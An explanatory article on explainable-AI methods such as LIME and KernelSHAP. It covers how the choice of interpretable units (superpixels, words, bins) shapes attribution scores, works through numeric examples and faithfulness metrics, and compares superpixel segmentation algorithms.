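# Interpretable Input Representations for Perturbation Explanations: Superpixels, Word Removal and Feature Binning

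## How does a perturbation explanation use an interpretable representation?

A perturbation explanation accounts for a single prediction of a machine-learning model by changing parts of the input and recording what happens to the output. If hiding the dog's head in a photograph lowers a model's "dog" score from 0.9 to 0.3, the head mattered to that prediction. The method treats the model as a black box, a function $f$ that takes an input and returns a number (usually the probability of one class). Because it doesn't need access to the model's internals, it works for both neural networks and random forests.

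A perturbation explanation hides parts of an input, so it first needs a definition of those parts. Treating each pixel of a 300 by 300 photograph as a part would produce 90,000 scores, too many for a reader to use. The explanation therefore uses an interpretable representation, which describes one input as a short list of human-readable units, such as image regions, words, ranges of values or stretches of a signal. A presence vector records which units a copy of the input keeps, with a 1 for each unit kept and a 0 for each unit switched off. The vector for the unaltered input is all ones.

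Sokol and Flach (2024) point out in *Interpretable representations in explainable AI* that most black-box models cannot make a prediction from an incomplete input. A text classifier will accept a text with a word deleted, but an image model needs a value for every pixel, so the software has to fill a switched-off region with something, such as a grey patch. This fill is called the replacement, and the model responds to it as it would to any other pixels.

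The idea comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). Researchers already knew how to imitate a complicated model with a simple one, called a surrogate model. LIME added a separation between the features the model uses and those used in the explanation. For example, a text classifier may run on word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader, while its explanation uses only words. Sokol, Hepburn and colleagues (2019), in *bLIMEy*, later split every explainer of this family into three exchangeable modules: the interpretable representation, the sampling of perturbed data, and the fitting of the surrogate.

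One of the 2016 experiments illustrates how much an explanation depends on the first module. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, and 10 of the students trusted the model. After the students saw explanations of the same predictions, only 3 trusted it, and the number who suspected that the model was using snow as a cue rose from 12 to 25. The explanations could highlight the snow because the segmentation had separated it from the animal. If the segmentation had merged the animal with the ground behind it, the highlighted region would have been much harder to interpret, even though the model would have been just as bad.

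### LIME step by step

A perturbation method can divide an image into $d$ superpixels, groups of pixels that are usually adjacent and similar in colour. *LIMEtree* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) uses a dog photograph with $d = 11$, which the neural network Inception v3 labels "Eskimo dog" with probability 83%. Eleven superpixels allow $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ patterns of presence and absence. A hundred allow more than $10^{30}$, so LIME samples $n$ presence vectors at random.

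LIME builds a perturbed copy of the image from each vector. The copy keeps the original pixels of every superpixel marked 1 in the vector and uses the replacement for every superpixel marked 0. LIME sends each copy to the model and stores the output.

LIME weights each copy by its closeness to the original, because some copies have lost most of their content and are weak evidence of how the model behaves near the original. The usual distance for images is the cosine distance between the copy's presence vector and the row of ones. If $s$ of the $d$ units are off, this distance is $D = 1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}$, and the weight is $\exp(-D^2 / 2\nu^2)$, where the bandwidth $\nu$ sets how fast the weight falls. At the default $\nu = 0.25$, a copy with half its units off has a weight of about 0.50, and a copy with three quarters off about 0.14. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really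 See in Images?*, note that the weight depends only on how many units are off. Hiding a superpixel that fills a third of the picture therefore lowers the weight as much as hiding a tiny one.

LIME then fits a linear surrogate to the stored outputs by weighted least squares:

$$\hat{\beta} = \arg\min_{\beta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i \Big( f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j z_{ij} \Big)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{d} \beta_j^2$$

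Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th perturbed copy and $f(x_i)$ is the model's output for it. The entry $z_{ij}$ is 1 if copy $i$ keeps unit $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\pi_i$ is the copy's weight. The intercept $\beta_0$ is the surrogate's estimate of the output with all units switched off. Each $\beta_j$ is the attribution of unit $j$, which is how much its presence raises or lowers the surrogate's output. The last term, with strength $\lambda$, is a ridge penalty that pulls the coefficients towards zero. Garreau and Mardaoui set $\lambda$ to zero in their analysis because the penalty hardly matters with 1,000 samples and around 100 superpixels. The 2016 paper instead controls complexity by selecting at most $K$ units with the Lasso, a regression method that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fitting only those units.

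The fitted coefficients are the explanation. In the dog photograph, the two largest, 0.4 and 0.3, belong to neighbouring superpixels. Software usually highlights only the five superpixels with the largest positive coefficients.

The formula leaves several choices open, and each needs a default. For images, the 2016 paper allows any standard superpixel algorithm and greys out absent regions. LIME's code uses quickshift, fills each absent superpixel with its own mean colour, and draws 1,000 samples, keeping each superpixel with probability one half. For text, the paper uses a bag of words and limits the number of words in the explanation. The code treats each distinct word as one unit, deletes all its occurrences together, and draws 5,000 samples. For tables, LIME's documentation gives defaults of quartile bins (four ranges that each hold a quarter of the training data) for every numerical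 feature, 5,000 samples, and a bandwidth of 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns.

The code's weight is the square root of the one in the paper, so distant samples count for more at the same nominal bandwidth. The coin flips also make the image version less local than its name suggests. With 100 superpixels, nearly every copy has between 35 and 65 of them off, and almost none has just two or three missing. The text version first draws how many words to remove, with every number equally likely, so it produces some nearly intact copies. Descriptions of the image replacement also differ. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, describe it as an average of neighbouring pixels. A comment in LIME's code calls it the mean colour of the whole image, which is not what the code computes.

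### A worked example

Suppose a photograph has three units, head, body and background, and the model's score is exactly 0.1 + 0.6 head + 0.2 body, where each name stands for 1 if the region is visible and 0 if the replacement covers it. The person asking for an explanation does not know this rule and can only query the model. Three units allow eight patterns:

| Head | Body | Background | Model's score | LIME's weight |
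|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.0003 |

Without the weights, the four patterns with the head visible average 0.8 and the four without it average 0.2, a difference of 0.6. For the body, the averages are 0.6 and 0.4, a difference of 0.2. For the background, both are 0.5, so the difference is 0. These three differences are the coefficients of the hidden rule.

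Least squares gives the same answer. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that when the bandwidth is very large, so that all samples count equally, LIME's coefficient for a unit approaches twice the difference between the mean output with that unit present and the mean output overall. For the head that is 2 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.6. Restoring LIME's weights doesn't change this coefficient, because a linear surrogate fits this model perfectly. A linear surrogate rarely fits a real model perfectly, and when it doesn't, the weights affect the coefficients.

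KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, uses the same units, presence vectors and linear surrogate with different weights. A copy that keeps $k$ of $d$ units has weight $(d-1) / \big[\binom{d}{k}\, k\, (d-k)\big]$, which is largest when almost all or almost none of the units are present. With 11 units, a copy that keeps one has a weight of 1/11 and a copy that keeps five has a weight of 1/1,386. The copies with all units or no units have infinite weight, so the surrogate must match the model exactly on both. Lundberg and Lee prove that with these weights and no penalty, the regression returns Shapley values, which come from game theory and give each unit its average contribution over every order in which the units could be added. On the photograph above, KernelSHAP also returns 0.6, 0.2 and 0. The two methods can give different results when units interact. If a model scored 0.9 only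 with all three regions visible and 0.1 otherwise, equal weights would give each region 0.2, and the surrogate would score the intact photograph at 0.5. KernelSHAP would give each region about 0.27, which adds up to 0.9 with the base of 0.1.

### Scores for comparing explanations

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME variants, lists fidelity and stability among LIME's known problems. Experiments that change the units need to measure both. Fidelity, often called faithfulness, is how well an explanation reflects what the model uses. Plausibility is how well an explanation matches what a person would expect, and an explanation can have either property without the other.

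The most common faithfulness scores for images are insertion and deletion, which *RISE* (2018) proposed. Both rank the pixels by attribution. Insertion starts with a blank image and restores the pixels from the highest-ranked down, while deletion starts with the original image and removes them in the same order. Each score is the area under the curve of the model's output, which *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) computes as the average output over the steps. A good explanation has a high insertion score and a low deletion score. Some papers, including *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), call the deletion procedure pixel-flipping.

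In the worked example, the correct ranking is head, body, background. Removing the regions in that order gives scores of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so the deletion score is about 0.17. Restoring them in the same order gives 0.7, 0.9 and 0.9, so the insertion score is about 0.83. The reverse ranking would get a deletion score of 0.57 and an insertion score of 0.43.

Symmetric Relevance Gain removes pixels twice, first starting with the most influential and then starting with the least influential. The score is the area from the second removal minus the area from the first, so higher is better. For the correct ranking above it is 0.57 − 0.17 = 0.40, and for the reversed ranking it is −0.40. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (2024) adopts this score partly because either area alone can rank explanations inconsistently when the fill colour changes. That study removes pixels in ten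 equal steps and replaces them with the image's mean value. All of these scores also need a replacement for whatever is removed, so they share some of the problems of the explanations they evaluate.

Surrogate R-squared measures how closely the linear surrogate follows the model on the perturbed copies. It is one minus the surrogate's weighted squared error divided by the weighted squared variation of the model's outputs around their mean. A value of 1 means a perfect fit, as with the head-and-body rule. For the model that needs all three regions at once, the equally weighted surrogate reaches only 0.43. LIME's code computes R-squared on the samples used to fit the surrogate, which inflates the value when there are many units and few samples.

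An explanation is stable if a second run gives the same answer. LIME samples at random, so two runs on one image can differ, and for a fixed number of samples they differ more when the image is divided into more superpixels. In the guarantee that Garreau and Mardaoui prove, the sufficient number of samples grows with the seventh power of the number of superpixels, but the bound is loose and far fewer may be enough in practice. Spearman agreement compares whole rankings by correlating the units' ranks in two runs. It is 1 for identical order, around 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for a complete reversal. Jaccard overlap compares only the top units, dividing the number in both lists by the number in either. Two top-five lists with four superpixels in common have an overlap of 4/6, or 0.67.

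Both stability measures assume that the runs share the same units. LIME's image code also draws a new random seed for the segmentation unless the user fixes one, so even two runs with identical settings may not have exactly the same units. When an experimenter changes the segmentation on purpose, superpixel 7 in one run has no counterpart in the other. The experimenter then has to give each pixel the attribution of the superpixel that contains it and compare the two resulting maps.

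## What can a list of present and absent parts not express?

Inception v3, the network that labelled the dog photograph, takes an image of 299 by 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 268,203 numbers. The presence vector for the same photograph has 11 entries. A function $h$ takes a presence vector and builds the matching copy of the photograph. The surrogate model therefore approximates the composite $g(z) = f(h(z))$, which has only 2,048 possible inputs. The explanation contains no information about how $f$ would treat pictures that $h$ cannot build.

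The most obvious loss is the inside of a unit. Suppose the superpixel with the dog's eyes and snout scores 0.4. The model may be responding to the eyes, to the snout, to the distance between them, or to a strip of fur that the segmentation happened to include, and the score would be the same. For linear models, $f(x) = \sum_u \lambda_u x_u$, where $x_u$ is the value of pixel $u$ and $\lambda_u$ is its weight, Garreau and Mardaoui prove that LIME gives a superpixel $J$ the score

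$$\beta_J = \sum_{u \in J} \lambda_u \,(\xi_u - \bar{\xi}_u)$$

Here $\xi_u$ is the pixel's original value and $\bar{\xi}_u$ its replacement. The explanation contains this total and none of its terms.

Removing a value also differs from changing it. Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME on a handwritten digit with a linear model whose weights grew towards the lower right corner. One superpixel in that area contained only black pixels, and its replacement was also black, so switching the superpixel off changed nothing and it scored 0. Brightening those pixels would have raised the output a lot. The score correctly describes the effect of removal, but it would mislead a reader who took it to mean that the model doesn't use this corner.

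In the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of superpixels can explain the label. The tint belongs to the whole picture, and no entry in the vector represents it. Tabular data has a similar problem. Sokol and Flach give the example of a food with 70 g of sugar per 100 g. If the unit is that exact value, foods with 0 g and 100 g both count as "absent". Using a range of values makes the unit less brittle, but values below and above the range are still both encoded as 0. The explanation therefore can't show whether slightly less sugar would have changed the prediction, or in which direction.

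A list of present and absent parts also cannot express order or position. The reviews "good, not bad" and "bad, not good" contain the same three words, so a bag of words gives them the same units. When LIME deletes words, it keeps the rest in their original order, and a model that is sensitive to order will react to that order in every copy. But LIME never reorders the words, so the explanation cannot separate the effect of order from the effects of the words. Similarly, if an image model recognises football by a ball close to a foot, the software can hide the ball or the foot, but it cannot move them apart.

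Finally, the vector describes only one input. Superpixel 7 of one photograph does not correspond to superpixel 7 of another, and a score for the word "not" in one review is no evidence about "not" in another. For tables, software can reuse the same bins for every row, but a 1 still means "in the same bin as the row being explained", so the vector's meaning changes from row to row. Two rows that share all their bins have identical vectors, even if the model gives them different predictions.

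### The representation and the question

Sokol and Flach conclude from limits like these that interpretable representations "define the question that these insights answer". Sokol and colleagues had earlier described what LIME estimates. For a numerical feature whose bin runs from 2 to 7, LIME estimates whether a value inside that range raises or lowers the prediction compared with a value outside it. For an image or a sentence, it estimates the effect of removing one superpixel or one word. These estimates don't show how the prediction would change if the value were 8 or if the words came in another order.

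On this view, two explanations of one prediction can disagree without either being wrong. If one segmentation has a unit for the snow and another has a unit for the snow together with the wolf's legs, both scores are correct because they measure the influence of different regions. Sokol and Flach infer that the units should depend on why someone asked for an explanation, and that a default segmentation will often not fit that reason because it takes no account of the person asking.

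The claim is persuasive, but a little too strong if "representation" means only the list of units. Sokol and Flach use the word more broadly, to include what happens when a unit is switched off, and what replaces it is certainly part of the question. The surrogate and the weights matter too. Sokol and colleagues note that the choice of surrogate should depend on whether someone wants to know "why class A?" or "why class A and not B?". In the derivation below, the same ten units on the same model score 0.002 each under one weighting and 0.1 each under another.

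### What happens to the scores when units split or merge

The effect of the division itself is easiest to see with the other choices held fixed. Assume that the software keeps each unit with probability one half, independently of the others, that all copies count equally, and that the surrogate is linear with no penalty. Because the units vary independently, least squares can treat them one at a time, and the coefficient of unit $j$ is a difference of two means:

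$$\beta_j = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(f, z_j)}{\operatorname{Var}(z_j)} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 0]$$

This equals Garreau and Mardaoui's expression from the previous section because the overall mean is halfway between the two conditional means. We also assume that merging two units leaves their replacement unchanged, which holds for a grey patch but not for LIME's mean colour.

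A list of present and absent parts can't express opposing effects within a single part. Suppose a classifier's raw score for "wolf" rises by 1 when a patch of grey fur is visible and falls by 1 when a collar is visible. As separate units, the fur scores 1 and the collar −1. If the segmentation puts both in one superpixel, that superpixel scores 0, because the output is the same whether it is present or absent. Taking more samples or using KernelSHAP doesn't help, because no perturbed copy of the image shows the fur without the collar. More generally, the formula for linear models gives a merged unit the sum of its parts' scores, so 0.6 and −0.2 become 0.4.

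Evidence that works jointly behaves differently. Suppose the model outputs 1 if all of $k$ parts are visible and 0 otherwise. With part $j$ absent, the output is always 0. With part $j$ present, the output is 1 only if the other $k-1$ parts are present too, which happens with probability $2^{-(k-1)}$. Each part therefore scores

$$\beta_j = 2^{-(k-1)} - 0 = 2^{-(k-1)}$$

Now suppose that any one of the $k$ parts is enough. With part $j$ present, the output is always 1. With part $j$ absent, the output is 1 unless the other $k-1$ parts are also absent, so its mean is $1 - 2^{-(k-1)}$. The difference is again $2^{-(k-1)}$, which for ten parts is 1/512, or about 0.002. A single unit that contains all ten parts scores 1 under either rule.

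Shapley values, which KernelSHAP estimates, dilute the evidence less. They average each part's effect on the output over all the orders in which the parts can be added. If the model requires all $k$ parts, only the last one added changes the output. If any one part is enough, only the first one added changes it. Each part is first in $1/k$ of the orders and last in $1/k$, so it scores $1/k$ in both cases.

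| Number of parts | Each part, equal weights | Sum over the parts | Each part, Shapley value | One merged unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.063 | 0.31 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.002 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 |

The sum column is the worrying one because the scores add up to the full effect when there are two parts, but to only 2% of it when there are ten.

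Garreau and Mardaoui tested the all-parts rule on handwritten digits, using a model that outputs 1 if every pixel of a chosen shape is brighter than a threshold. They ran LIME five times with 1,000 samples, and the coefficients matched the theory, at about $2^{-(k-1)}$ for each of the $k$ superpixels that the shape touched and about 0 for the rest. How much of the shape each superpixel contained made no difference. If a shape lies almost wholly inside one superpixel and extends slightly into a neighbour, both get a coefficient of about one half. Shifting a boundary by a few pixels can therefore halve the coefficient of the superpixel that contains nearly all of the shape.

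Dilution also changes rankings. Suppose ten parts together raise a model's output by 0.8, but only if all ten are visible, and an eleventh part raises it by 0.05 on its own. Garreau and Mardaoui also show that LIME's coefficients are linear in the model, so we can calculate the scores for the two effects separately. With equal weights, each of the ten parts scores 0.8/512, about 0.0016, and the eleventh scores 0.05, roughly 32 times as much. Shapley values give the ten parts 0.08 each and rank the eleventh last. If the larger effect required twenty parts instead, their Shapley values would be 0.04 each, and the part that acts alone would rank first under both methods.

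Random sampling makes the small scores even harder to find. Among 1,000 random copies, about one keeps all ten parts. The typical sampling error of a coefficient in the pure ten-part model is about 0.002, as large as the coefficient, so it is hard to distinguish a decisive part from an irrelevant one from a single run.

Regrouping some parts can change the score of a part that stays the same. The model from the previous section gives 0.9 when the head, the body and the background are all visible, and 0.1 otherwise. With three units and equal weights, the head scores 0.2. Merging the body with the background raises the head's score to 0.4, although neither the head's outline nor the model has changed. The head's Shapley value also rises, from about 0.27 to 0.4.

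All-or-nothing rules are extreme, and real models mix them with additive effects. They still illustrate a real problem, because neighbouring superpixels and neighbouring words depend heavily on one another, as Sokol and Flach point out. Ten pieces of a face probably act more like joint evidence than like ten independent contributions.

### How distance weights change the result

Equal weights are a simplification, since LIME gives more weight to copies close to the original. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) solves the least-squares problem for a related family of weights. The paper is about cooperative games, where players correspond to units and a coalition's value corresponds to the model's output. With equal weights, a player's coefficient is the Banzhaf index, a measure of voting power. The paper generalizes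 this by letting each player join with probability $p$ instead of one half and weighting each coalition by its probability. A value of $p$ near 1 gives more weight to nearly intact inputs.

The calculation for joint evidence carries over. If the model requires all $k$ parts, each scores $p^{k-1}$, and if any one is enough, each scores $(1-p)^{k-1}$. The two scores are equal at $p = 1/2$ and diverge quickly as $p$ rises. With ten parts and $p = 0.9$, each part scores 0.39 if all are required and one billionth if any one is enough. In a nearly intact photograph, removing one of ten necessary parts destroys the prediction, while removing one of ten interchangeable parts does nothing because others remain. Focusing on the neighbourhood of the input therefore raises the scores of necessary parts and lowers those of redundant ones.

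Averaging both expressions over $p$ from 0 to 1 gives $1/k$, the Shapley value. Marichal and Mathonet therefore interpret the Shapley and Banzhaf indexes as centres of mass of this family.

LIME's own weights follow a different curve but shift the scores in the same direction. For an image with exactly ten units, all of them relevant, the default bandwidth of 0.25 gives each unit a score of about 0.004 if the model needs all ten and about 0.000002 if one is enough. The second score is so small because the output changes only in the copy with every unit off, and that copy has a weight of 0.0003. If the ten relevant units are among 100, the weights hardly matter, because nearly every copy has about half its units off and so gets a similar weight. Both scores then stay close to 0.002.

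A finer division can make decisive evidence look unimportant, and a coarser one can hide evidence that points in opposite directions. The first error is easier to detect. When ten necessary parts each score 0.002, the linear surrogate has an R-squared of about 0.01, so anyone who checks the fit will see that something is wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues recommend showing users such an estimate of faithfulness, but it can't reveal that the effects of the fur and the collar cancel when the two are merged into one unit. The merged unit has no effect in the perturbed copies, so the surrogate fits it perfectly. The only way to find the cancellation is to divide the unit and query the model again.

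The opposite check, whether several superpixels act as one, takes less work. One can keep the fine segmentation, switch the whole group on and off together, and average the change. *Influence and interaction indexes for pseudo-Boolean functions* (2012) derives group scores of this kind, called influence indexes, from a least-squares problem. Choosing the group is difficult because there are far too many subsets to try them all.

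### Losing information on purpose

A defender of short lists can reply that the representation is meant to leave out this detail. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand it, even if every weight is shown. They suggest that $K$, their limit on the number of units shown, could be higher for users who can handle more. Sokol and Flach make the same point about tables, where merging values into ranges produces the sparsity that people often need. They ask only that the merging discard redundant information, and in some cases they would merge more, for example by joining scattered pieces of an image's background into one unit.

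This is a good reason to have few units, but it doesn't help in choosing them. The limit $K$ can't make up for a poor choice either, because LIME applies it after dividing the input, and ten necessary parts with scores of 0.002 are among the first left out of a short list. Ten units drawn around the things a person wants to know about would take no more effort to read than ten arbitrary ones.

Another response is to keep the units and replace the linear surrogate. Sokol and Flach's *LIMEtree* fits a regression tree to the model's outputs on the perturbed copies. Each branching point tests whether one superpixel is present, so a path from the root to a leaf describes a combination of units, such as "head present, body absent". The leaf holds the predicted probabilities of several classes for that combination. A tree with a chain of ten tests and 11 leaves can exactly represent the rule that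 all ten parts must be visible, which a linear surrogate cannot. Because one tree covers several classes, a reader can also compare "Eskimo dog" with its nearest rival under the same combination, whereas LIME would fit a separate model for each class.

A complete tree over $d$ units has $2^d$ leaves and reproduces the model exactly on every pattern of presence and absence. This holds for images but not for tables, where one pattern can represent many different rows.

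The tree is more accurate but harder to read. The complete tree for the dog photograph would have 2,048 leaves in place of 11 coefficients. A shallower tree is easier to read, but it gives one average prediction for all the patterns that end in the same leaf. A tree also can't reveal evidence that cancels inside a unit, because it can only test whole units from the segmentation.

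## How do superpixel algorithms divide an image?

Linear and tree surrogates both depend on how the input is segmented. For images, the segments usually come from general computer-vision algorithms, which researchers also use to prepare images for tasks such as compression. LIME's code includes wrappers for quickshift, SLIC and Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher. It also accepts any function that takes an image and returns a segment number for every pixel, so a user can supply compact watershed or a plain grid.

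We can compare superpixel algorithms using an imagined photograph, 224 by 224 pixels, of a black-and-white collie standing on smooth snow. The dog's black body fills about 100 by 60 pixels and contrasts sharply with the snow, but its white chest is almost the same colour. A red ball, ten pixels across, lies some way from the dog.

### Quickshift

Quickshift treats each pixel as a point with five coordinates, two for position and three for colour. The colours are in CIELAB, a colour space where distances roughly match visible differences and black and white are 100 apart. Garreau (2022), in *How to scale hyperparameters for quickshift image segmentation*, describes the version in scikit-image, the Python library that LIME uses. It starts by giving every pixel $i$ a density:

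$$P_i = \sum_{u \in C_i} \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert p_i - p_u \rVert^2 + \lVert c_i - c_u \rVert^2}{2k_s^2}\right)$$

Here $p$ is a pixel's position, $c$ is its colour multiplied by a setting called the ratio, and $k_s$ is the kernel size. The window $C_i$ is a square that reaches $3k_s$ pixels in each direction. A pixel near a sharp edge has a lower density than one deep inside an evenly coloured patch, because the pixels across the edge add almost nothing to the sum.

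Quickshift then links each pixel to the nearest denser pixel in its window, measuring distance in all five coordinates. A pixel with no denser pixel in its window is a peak. The algorithm then deletes every link longer than the maximum distance, and each group of pixels still connected forms a superpixel. The maximum distance limits the length of each link but not the length of a chain of links, so one superpixel can stretch across a gradual change from light to dark.

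LIME sets the ratio to 0.2, the kernel size to 4 and the maximum distance to 200. The ratio shrinks colour differences to a fifth, which gives position more influence, and the kernel size makes the window reach 12 pixels in each direction. The maximum distance has no effect because no link comes close to 200. Two pixels in the same window are at most 17 pixels apart, and the most different screen colours are only about 52 apart after the shrinking.

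No setting fixes the number of superpixels, but Garreau derives the expected number of peaks for flat areas with a little noise, using a slightly simplified version of the algorithm. Each pixel is about equally likely to be the densest in its window, so the number of peaks is roughly the area of the image divided by the area of the window. With LIME's settings, that means one superpixel per 576 pixels, or about 87 in a flat image of 224 by 224. When the maximum distance $d_m$ is shorter than the window's reach, the rate is one per $\pi d_m^2$ pixels.

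This formula shows how much the settings matter. Scikit-image has its own defaults, listed on pydocs' *quickshift* page. *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* (2024) lowers the maximum distance to 7 but keeps LIME's other settings. Visualime, another implementation of LIME, uses a different set of values.

| Settings | Ratio | Kernel size | Maximum distance | Predicted superpixels, flat 224 × 224 image |
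|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.2 | 4 | 200 | 87 |
| scikit-image | 1.0 | 5 | 10 | 160 |
| *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations* | 0.2 | 4 | 7 | 326 |
| visualime | 0.7 | 5 | 6 | 444 |

These figures are rough, and real photographs can be far from them. The example photograph in the stratified-sampling paper has only 84 superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui put the usual number for LIME at around 100, while *Explanation of Unintended Radiated Emission Classification via LIME* (2020) reports about 200 for 224-by-224-pixel spectrograms, which are pictures of a signal's frequencies over time.

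The number of superpixels also grows with image size. One of Garreau's photographs had 20 superpixels at half size and 87 at full size, and doubling the kernel size reduced the full-size count to 19. With LIME's settings, a flat 32 by 32 pixel thumbnail should have fewer than two superpixels. *An Adversarial Approach for Explaining the Predictions of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) suggests a smaller kernel for low-resolution images.

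In the collie photograph, quickshift should follow the outline of the black body and divide the body into about ten superpixels. Garreau proves that when two flat patches meet at a straight border and their colours differ by at least three times the kernel size, density rises away from the border, so nearby links point away from it. The proof assumes a kernel size of at least 5, but the same rule at LIME's kernel size of 4 would require a colour difference of 12, or 60 before the ratio scales it down. Black fur and snow easily exceed this difference. If the chest differs from the snow by 8 before scaling, a snow pixel adds 92% as much to a chest pixel's density as another chest pixel at the same distance would. Quickshift then treats the chest and snow almost as one patch, and some superpixels will contain both.

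The ball has a strong colour contrast, but LIME's settings merge it with the snow. It is so small that the density at its centre is only about half that in open snow. The centre therefore isn't a peak, and quickshift links it to a denser snow pixel nearby. Red and white are far apart in colour, so scikit-image's maximum distance of 10 would delete that link and leave the ball as its own superpixel, while LIME's maximum of 200 keeps the link.

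Quickshift also adds a tiny amount of random noise to the densities to break ties, which is why LIME passes it a random seed. In a perfectly uniform area, such as overexposed snow, all densities are equal away from the edges, so the noise alone determines where the superpixels lie.

### SLIC

SLIC (simple linear iterative clustering) is a local version of k-means, a method that groups points around moving centres. The user requests $k$ segments, and SLIC places $k$ centres on a regular grid. In an image of $N$ pixels, the spacing between centres is $S = \sqrt{N/k}$. With 49 segments in a 224 by 224 image, the spacing is $\sqrt{50{,}176/49} = 32$ pixels.

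Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, describe the remaining steps. SLIC moves each centre to the flattest spot among the nine pixels around it, so that no centre starts on an edge. It then compares each pixel with the centres whose search areas, here 64 by 64 pixels, contain it, and assigns the pixel to the centre with the smallest distance

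$$D = \sqrt{d_c^2 + \left(\frac{d_s}{S}\right)^2 m^2}$$

where $d_c$ is the difference in colour, $d_s$ the distance in position and $m$ the compactness. Each centre moves to the average position and colour of its pixels, and the assignment repeats until the centres barely move. Stray pieces that have lost contact with their segment join a neighbouring one.

The user can therefore control the number of segments and their average size, but only approximately, because the final clean-up can change the count. The compactness $m$ controls their shape. Suppose a pixel on the collie's chest is 24 pixels from a centre in the chest, with a colour difference of 2, and 10 pixels from a centre in the snow, with a colour difference of 8. At $m = 10$ the combined distances are 7.8 and 8.6, so the pixel is assigned to the chest segment. At $m = 20$ they are 15.1 and 10.2, so it is assigned to the snow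 segment. Black fur differs so much in colour from the snow that the border follows the collie's outline at either setting.

About six of the 49 segments cover the black body. The ball covers 79 pixels, while the average segment covers 1,024, so SLIC will usually treat the ball as a stray fragment and merge it into the snow.

### Felzenszwalb-Huttenlocher

The algorithm of Pedro Felzenszwalb and Daniel Huttenlocher treats the image as a graph in which edges connect neighbouring pixels. The weight $w$ of an edge is the colour difference between its two pixels. Every pixel starts as its own region. The algorithm goes through the edges from the smallest weight to the largest, and whenever an edge connects two different regions $A$ and $B$, it merges them if

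$$w \le \min\left( I(A) + \frac{T}{|A|},\; I(B) + \frac{T}{|B|} \right)$$

Here $I(A)$ is the weight of the last edge that enlarged region $A$ (zero for a single pixel), $|A|$ is its number of pixels, and $T$ is a threshold. At $T = 500$, a region of 10 pixels allows a difference up to 50 above $I(A)$, but a region of 5,000 pixels allows only 0.1 above it. Regions therefore merge less easily as they grow, until they merge only across very faint borders.

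The program has two further settings, one for smoothing the image beforehand and one for the minimum region size. Its README, in the copy at NCIT Cluster, gives typical values of 0.5 for the smoothing, 500 for the threshold and 20 pixels for the minimum size. A user can't set a maximum size or the number of segments, or directly control their shape. Schallner and colleagues are therefore nearly right that the algorithm has no direct control over the size or number of segments, the exception being the minimum size.

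The snow in the collie photograph could become one region of tens of thousands of pixels. The chest would probably join it, because the algorithm tests the faintest edge between two regions first, and one blurred stretch of outline can merge them. The black body would form one or a few large regions. The ball would keep its own region, since its border is strong and it exceeds the 20-pixel minimum.

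LIME's weights ignore the size of each region, so they work poorly for such unequal regions. visualime's *image segmentation* guide therefore advises users of this algorithm to measure distance between the images themselves.

### Compact watershed

Watershed algorithms begin with a gradient image, where each pixel's value measures how abruptly the picture changes there. They treat this value as height, so uniform areas become valleys and edges become ridges. Flooding starts from a set of markers, each with its own label. The algorithm puts the markers' neighbouring pixels in a queue, then repeatedly removes the pixel with the lowest gradient, gives it the label of the flood that reached it, and adds its neighbours to the queue. Floods from different markers meet at the ridges.

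The compact version also uses a pixel's distance from the marker, which makes the segments rounder and more equal in size. The number of markers sets the number of segments, the spacing between markers sets the typical segment size, and a compactness setting controls the shape. visualime uses 250 markers and a compactness of 0.001.

With 49 evenly spaced markers and low compactness, the floods would meet along the outline of the black body. There is hardly any ridge between the chest and the snow, so the border there would depend mostly on where the markers are. The ball can form its own segment only if a marker falls inside it, which has about a 1 in 13 chance. visualime computes the gradient from a grey version of the image, so a red ball on grass of equal brightness would have no ridge around it.

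### The regular grid

A grid divides the image into equal rectangles. The user sets the number of rows and columns, which fixes the number, size and shape of the rectangles exactly, so they don't adapt to the image's content. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compare a 7 by 7 grid with SLIC at 49 centres. On a 224 by 224 image, each square of that grid is 32 pixels wide, the same as the SLIC spacing above.

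Grid squares along the collie's outline contain both fur and snow. If the dog stood 16 pixels further to the right, the grid would cut it in different places. A grid line has about an even chance of cutting the ball, and even an uncut ball shares its square with more than 900 pixels of snow. But a grid needs no random seed, and each square covers the same pixel positions in every image of the same size.

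### Similar pixels are not always one object

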